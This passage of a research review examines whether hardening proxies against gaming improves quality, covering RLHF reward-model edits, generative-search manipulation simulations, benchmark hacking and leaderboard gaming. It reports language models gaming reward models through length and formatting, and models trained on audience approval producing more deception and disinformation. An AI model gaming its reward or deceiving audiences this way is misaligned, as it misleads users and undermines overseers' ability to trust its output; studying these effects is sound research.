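Length rose and gold reward eventually fell in all six rows, including those where the researchers had made formatting more rewarding. So hardening alone can't explain the decline, although it looks like gaming moved from formatting to length and lowered quality as a result. Of the two edits that made both headers and lists less rewarding, one reduced quality more than the edit that made both more rewarding, and the other reduced it much less.

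The edits that lowered the reward for headers also went too far to count as clean hardening. Before the edits, deleting headers and bold text lowered the proxy score by 0.17 and the gold reward by 0.31, so the reward model undervalued them. The edits cut their reward by a further 0.67, turning it into a penalty of about 0.5. Formatting as a whole was overvalued, since deleting headers and list markers together lowered the proxy score by 0.49 and the gold reward by only 0.22. A better edit would have halved the reward for heavy formatting without penalizing headers.

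The edit in the second row looked best for gold reward after 30 steps but was the worst after 200, so a short trial would have led a developer to choose the wrong edit. Wang and colleagues found the same reversal when they equalized the spread of scores across reward models, and again when they used a different training algorithm.

### The KL penalty and the move to other tricks

In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues built two reward models, one that rewarded formatting more and one that rewarded it less, by the same designed amount and with the same spread of scores. They trained three of the Qwen models against each for 400 steps, at three strengths of the KL penalty. The experiment therefore varied both the reward for formatting and the penalty, again without fixing the distance from the starting model. The changes below are relative to a placebo at the same penalty.

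| KL penalty | Formatting less rewarding: gold reward | Formatting less rewarding: length in tokens | Formatting more rewarding: gold reward | Formatting more rewarding: length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.01 | −3 | −0.02 | +23 |
| 0.005 | −0.07 | +150 | −0.11 | +100 |
| 0.00125 | −0.48 | +261 | −0.13 | +99 |

With the strongest penalty, models used less formatting when it was rewarded less, their answers didn't get longer, and quality hardly changed. With the weakest penalty, every answer grew to the length limit and gold reward fell by about half a standard deviation. A strong penalty therefore seems to keep a model from replacing one way of gaming the reward with another, at least for these three models.

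The two-feature calculation predicts that a model trained against a hardened reward stays closer to its starting point if the penalty is unchanged. In these experiments, however, models moved further when formatting was made less rewarding than when it was made more rewarding. This is probably because they already used headers and lists heavily and had to unlearn this, whereas the calculation starts from a model that hasn't yet learned to game the reward. A developer who patches a reward model partway through training also starts from a model that has already learned to game it.

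The calculation did better at predicting which features would change. It implies that a feature becomes more common in proportion to its covariance, across answers to the same prompt, with the change in reward. Wang and colleagues estimated this from 16 answers per prompt before any training. In the main experiment, the estimates gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the forecasts for the six models agreed, and explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, lists and length. The edited rewards for individual features alone explained 50%, and almost none of the change in length. Longer answers tend to contain more headers, so a higher reward for headers also favours length.

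After 200 steps, the models had moved only about a quarter of the distance implied by the formula for the end of training. Longer runs levelled off at about half the implied distance. Predictions of how far a model will move under a given penalty are therefore likely to be too high, even when the predicted direction is correct.

The same method predicted gaming better than quality. When it was applied afterwards to 13 of the fixes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, such as audits and length penalties, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the fixes' effects on unbacked reward at step 100, but only 0.40 with their effects on gold reward.

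### Replacing the whole reward model

Wang and colleagues also replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 comparisons, with better ones, keeping the KL penalty at 0.005. Switching to a Qwen reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons raised gold reward by 0.27 standard deviations after 200 steps and reduced the gap between proxy and gold reward by 0.38. Switching to a Llama reward model trained on 20,000 comparisons raised gold reward by 0.07 and reduced the gap by 0.14. Unlike the effects of the single-feature edits, these gains didn't reverse between 30 and 200 steps.

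With every replacement reward model, answers became longer and more heavily formatted, even as their quality rose. A developer who judged the new reward models by counting headers or words would have concluded that gaming had increased.

The replacements were better all round, so they don't show what removing a single bias would achieve. They do suggest that general accuracy helps, although models trained against the two equally accurate reward models learned different tricks, and Razin and colleagues showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a model very slowly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frick and colleagues, which compared several ways of evaluating reward models and found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted the results of RLHF.

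## Evidence from content and AI models that compete for rank

A reward model scores one language model's answers, but a search engine or leaderboard ranks the work of many people competing for the top places. No published study appears to have measured quality under such a ranking, made the ranking harder to game, let competitors adjust, and then measured quality again. The closest is a simulation of generative search that compares several defences against manipulation. Most of the other evidence shows how competitors game a ranking or how a correction reorders existing work, but not what competitors produce after a correction.

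### Pages rewritten for a fixed ranker

Generative search engines write an answer and cite the web pages it draws on. Site owners edit their pages to get cited, a practice known as generative engine optimization. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many owners keep doing this. (This is Qianwen Gao of Berkeley, not Leo Gao, who ran the OpenAI experiments on over-optimization.)

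The experiment used 20 queries in each of six domains, with 5 to 10 pages per query. In each of 20 rounds, a language model ranked the pages. A regression on 25 features, such as word count and the number of headings, then identified the five that best distinguished the top 10% of pages from the rest. A second model rewrote about 29% of the other pages to resemble those top pages on the five features, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing. A third model rated the accuracy, completeness and usefulness of every page from 1 to 5.

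The main result concerns "quality–ranking alignment", the rank correlation between a page's quality and its similarity to the current winners on the five features.

| Domain | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds | Alignment at start | Alignment after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 | 3.62 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Video games | 2.27 | 2.23 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Books | 3.02 | 2.84 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
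| Web | 2.91 | 2.83 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| News | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Debate | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Alignment fell in all six domains, while quality fell by only 0.03 points on average and rose in retail. This could happen if weak pages copied features that good pages already had. Those features would then be weaker evidence of which pages were good, even if no page got worse. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a search engine loses information in a similar way when some site owners are better at manipulation than others.

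In three of the domains, Gao and colleagues also ran a version that rewrote pages toward randomly chosen features. When pages copied the winners, alignment fell by 0.05 in retail, 0.07 in debate and 0.10 in news. With random rewriting, it rose slightly in retail and debate and fell by 0.04 in news. So copying the winners probably caused most of the decline. But the correlations were weak from the start and fluctuated a lot. In news, alignment was 0.19 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and 0.06 after 20. The published comparison with random rewriting also omits quality, so repeated rewriting of any kind could have caused the drop in the quality of book pages.

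This simulation shows that competition can make a proxy less informative, but it doesn't test the effect of making the proxy harder to game, because the ranker never changes. Instructing the ranker to ignore headings, for example, could test part of the question. That would still miss the scale effect, because the simulated owners can rewrite without effort or expense and so have no reason to do it less when they gain less from it.

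### Rewarding supported claims in generative search

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) do vary the defence in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*. In their simulation, each query has five candidate pages. In each of five rounds, a program rewrites a supplier's pages to win more citations, and the search engine then compares the old and new versions and updates its defence.

The paper compares four defences. The first, a prompt warning, labels suspicious pages, moves them down the list and tells the model that writes the answer to be careful with them. The second, rejection, removes suspicious pages. The third, a keyword filter, looks for 24 phrases, such as "expert-curated". The fourth, the paper's own verifiable-content rewards (VCR), combines a penalty for manipulation with a reward for useful facts.

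Under VCR, a rewrite becomes more suspicious if it follows patterns that the engine has learned to associate with manipulation. It becomes less suspicious for each factual claim that the old version supports and the new version makes easier to find:

adjusted suspicion = suspicion − min(cap, credit per claim × supported claims)

Suppose a revised page about earbuds gives more prominence to their battery life, weight and sweat resistance, all of which the old page mentioned. It earns credit for three claims, but calling the earbuds "industry-leading" earns none and may make the page look more suspicious. The engine then ranks the least suspicious pages first.

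Xu and colleagues add the reward because a penalty alone can hurt good pages. In their theory, the best penalty gets weaker as manipulative features become more correlated with quality, and above a certain correlation it is zero. The length penalty in the RLHF experiments had the same problem, since longer answers were often somewhat better.

The table shows the results for online shopping queries. A language model rated quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

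| Defence | Visibility gained or kept by rewriting that the defence removed | Supplier's visibility compared with before rewriting | Quality of rewritten pages | Factual accuracy of rewritten pages | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.724 | 0.778 | 0.506 |
| Rejection | 50.2% | −50.8% | 0.741 | 0.788 | 0.515 |
| Keyword filter | −1.0% | 0.0% | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.515 |
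| VCR | 14.4% | +2.2% | 0.760 | 0.820 | 0.520 |

VCR gave the best pages and answers, although the differences between answers are small and reported without error estimates. Rejection, the harshest penalty, also led to better pages than the warning did. That is weak evidence for hardening, because neither penalty was compared with having no defense.

In a separate test, where the engine searches several times before answering, answer quality was 0.584 with no defence, 0.578 with the prompt warning and 0.600 with VCR. The warning cut the supplier's visibility by 28%, compared with only 3% for VCR. Answers were slightly worse overall with the warning, although the score for how well sources supported them rose from 0.526 to 0.562. Penalising gaming therefore improved answers here only when combined with a reward for quality. Because VCR does both, its advantage can't be attributed to hardening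 alone.

The paper's headline measure, called Net, is harder to interpret. Let v₀ be the supplier's visibility before rewriting, v₁ its visibility after rewriting with no defence, and v₂ its visibility with the defence. Net adds the share of visibility that the defence removes to the supplier's gain over its starting point:

Net = (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ + (v₂ − v₀)/v₀ = v₂ × (1/v₀ − 1/v₁)

If rewriting raises visibility, Net increases with v₂, so for a given set of rewrites, an engine would score higher on Net by removing less of the supplier's gain. Judging by VCR's figures in the shopping results, its rewrites would have raised visibility by about 19% without any defence, compared with less than 1% for the rewrites made under the prompt warning. VCR's large lead on Net therefore comes mainly from rewrites that the engine would cite more anyway. Those rewrites may well be better, as the quality ratings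 suggest, but Net isn't evidence that users are better protected.

The supplier can still game VCR in some ways. Xu and colleagues let the supplier create an outside page that backed up its fabricated claims. The engine missed many of the fabrications when it checked claims against that page instead of the old version. Checking against the old version prevents this, but a false claim already in the old version can earn credit, and a supplier can split one claim into several. A new page can't earn the reward because it has no old version.

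The simulation also has less competition than the creators' game, because only one supplier's pages change and no rival rewrites its own in response. And like the site owners in *CHASE*, the supplier isn't burdened by its effort in a way that would make it invest less once gaming became harder. It went on rewriting after rejection halved its visibility, whereas a real publisher who lost half her traffic might stop investing in her pages.

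### Platforms that demoted clickbait

Real platforms have made their rankings harder to game. In 2012, YouTube started ranking recommended videos by how long people watched instead of how often they clicked. In 2014, Facebook started demoting links that many people clicked but quickly came back from. In 2016, it added a classifier that recognized clickbait from the wording of headlines.

These changes lowered κ for sensational titles and are the closest real-world counterparts to hardening in a creators' contest. But neither company appears to have published independent ratings of the content before and after the changes, and no outside study seems to provide them. Fewer clickbait headlines or longer viewing times wouldn't show whether quality improved. A creator paid by watch time can make a better video or stretch the same material over more minutes, much as the language models in the reward-editing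 experiment used fewer headers and wrote longer answers.

### Benchmark hacking in machine learning contests

People who build AI models compete on benchmarks much as creators compete for recommendations. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), an earlier version of *Performance Manipulation*, examines when such a contest leads people to work on the score instead of the model. Creative work improves the model for other tasks, while mechanistic work, such as tuning, only raises the score.

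Some tuning is normal, so the definition of hacking needs a baseline. Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant's work in the contest with what the same person would do without prizes:

payoff in the contest = prize + private benefit from the score − cost of total effort

payoff in the baseline = private benefit from the score − cost of total effort

The private benefit includes things like reputation. Someone engages in benchmark hacking if the contest leads them to do more mechanistic work than in the baseline without leading them to do more creative work.

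In the model, mechanistic work adds the same number of points whoever does it, while creative work adds more points for people with more ability. An example with invented numbers shows why this leads low-ability contestants to hack. Tuning, which is mechanistic work, adds 10 points an hour at first, and the rate falls by one point with each hour spent on it. An hour of creative work always adds 3 points for a low-ability contestant and 6 for a high-ability one. Work gets more tiring with each hour, so a contestant who has worked for e hours stops when another hour would be worth less than e. A point is worth 1 without a contest and more with one.

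| Value of a point | Low ability: hours of tuning | Low ability: hours of creative work | High ability: hours of tuning | High ability: hours of creative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no contest) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 (small prizes) | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 (large prizes) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

With small prizes, the low-ability contestant hacks, because she adds an hour of tuning and no creative work. After six hours of tuning, another hour still adds 4 points, more than the 3 she would get from creative work. The high-ability contestant switches to creative work after four hours of tuning, so he spends all the extra hours he works because of the contest on creative work.

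With large prizes, the low-ability contestant no longer counts as a hacker, even though she tunes for seven hours instead of six. She now works long enough to use up the best opportunities for tuning and then starts on creative work. Steeper prizes generally reduce hacking in the model this way, because everyone aims for a higher score and, for more people, the easiest way to reach it includes some creative effort.

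Competition never reduces anyone's creative effort in this model. A contestant who hacks does no creative work in the contest, but would have done none without it either. The term "benchmark hacking" can suggest that contests divert people from better work, but the theorem doesn't support that claim.

The result about prizes is also narrower than it sounds, because one set of prizes counts as steeper than another only if the gap between each place and the next is at least as large. Prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than 6, 5, 4 and 3. Moving money from second place to first doesn't count, because it shrinks the gap between second and third. If last place already gets nothing and the total is fixed, no set of prizes is steeper than any other. The theorem therefore applies more to raising the stakes than to dividing a fixed budget.

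Steeper prizes don't make a benchmark harder to game, but the later version of the paper also varies how productive mechanistic work is. It attributes increases in this productivity to advances in AI, since AI tools can now do much of the tuning. Above a certain level of AI capability, mechanistic work adds so much to the score that nobody does creative work, and scores no longer reveal ability. Below that level, high-ability contestants distinguish themselves through creative work. A contest host could therefore restore creative effort by making mechanistic work less productive.

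The example gives the same answer. If an hour of tuning adds half as many points and a point is still worth 1.5, the low-ability contestant goes from six hours of tuning and no creative work to four hours of tuning and half an hour of creative work. The high-ability contestant gives up tuning and does nine hours of creative work instead of five. Quality rises because nothing ties tuning to creative work in the way that users' tolerance ties clickbait to quality in the creators' game. (The example keeps the value of a point fixed, although in a real contest it would depend on how everyone else responded.)

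### What the Kaggle data can show

The two versions of the paper test the theory differently on Kaggle competitions. The earlier version uses 26 competitions and infers effort from each contestant's scores over time, assuming that creative work produces steady improvement and tuning produces erratic scores. Contestants with more community upvotes, its measure of ability, tended to improve more steadily. But tuning a model with leaderboard feedback can also produce steady improvement, so steadiness is a rough measure of creativity.

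The earlier version also reports that competitions with three or fewer prizes had higher scores and steadier improvement, as the theory predicts. The regressions can't establish this, because everyone in a competition faces the same prizes and the regressions fit a separate average for each competition. They can show whether skilled contestants respond to prizes differently from less skilled ones, but not whether steeper prizes make contestants in general more creative.

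The later version's main tests use counts of techniques in contestants' scripts and leave out prizes. The average script used about 13 mechanistic techniques and one creative one. Among less skilled contestants, each additional creative technique was associated with a score about 0.86 percentage points higher, and each additional mechanistic one with a score about 0.05 points higher. Creative work therefore seems to have helped even on the contest's own measure, although a creative technique may take far longer to develop. The labels are also uncertain, since a stronger language model agreed with only 63% of the first model's "creative" labels.

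Neither version compares contests before and after tuning became less rewarding, so neither measures the effect of hardening.

### Private tests and style on AI leaderboards

Language model developers compete on public leaderboards, where a high rank attracts customers and press coverage. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

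Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would remove this error, but not the advantage of a developer who had used the private tests to learn which style voters like.

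Large developers also got more data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's results on a similar test by up to 112%. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting private versions and barring developers from withdrawing scores. Both rules would make gaming harder, but nobody has measured what developers would build under them.

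Other corrections change the score itself. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, uses a language model to judge each answer against one from a reference model, and the judge tends to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) estimates how much of each preference comes from the difference in length, then calculates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. When one GPT-4 model was asked to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

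The correction cuts the effect of verbosity on the win rate by about three quarters, which makes the ranking harder to game. It's less clear that the new ranking is closer to true quality, because Chatbot Arena's voters also like long, heavily formatted answers. The Arena's operators introduced a similar correction in August 2024, called style control, which adjusts for length, headers, bold text and lists. With it applied, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

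Both corrections re-score answers that already exist. Quality would rise if developers responded by working on substance instead of padding their answers, but they could also look for a feature that the correction misses. The optional correction hadn't ended tuning for voters by April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized for conversation. That version came second on the main leaderboard, while the version that Meta released to the public later placed 32nd. Because the main leaderboard didn't yet adjust for style, this is little evidence of how developers respond when it does.

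### Models trained to win an audience

Developers can also train models directly on success with an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three markets in which language models compete by writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news stories. Another language model simulated an audience with a range of invented personalities and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained two small open models on the audience's choices and used a separate language model to look for harmful content.

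| Market | Increase in success | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Training made deception more common even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audience could reject a message but couldn't check most of the facts, so an invented product feature can win a sale, much as a misleading title wins a click.

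This is evidence that rewarding success with an audience can reward gaming, but the experiment doesn't vary how hard the audience is to deceive. It also doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of training on audience approval, which can produce flattering or misleading answers even when a model has no rivals. To test hardening, an experiment could give some audiences a fact-checker, retrain the models against each audience, and compare how deceptive and how useful their writing is. If the models replaced false claims with accurate information, hardening would have raised quality. If they switched to emotional appeals that a fact-checker can't reject, deception could fall without the information getting any better.
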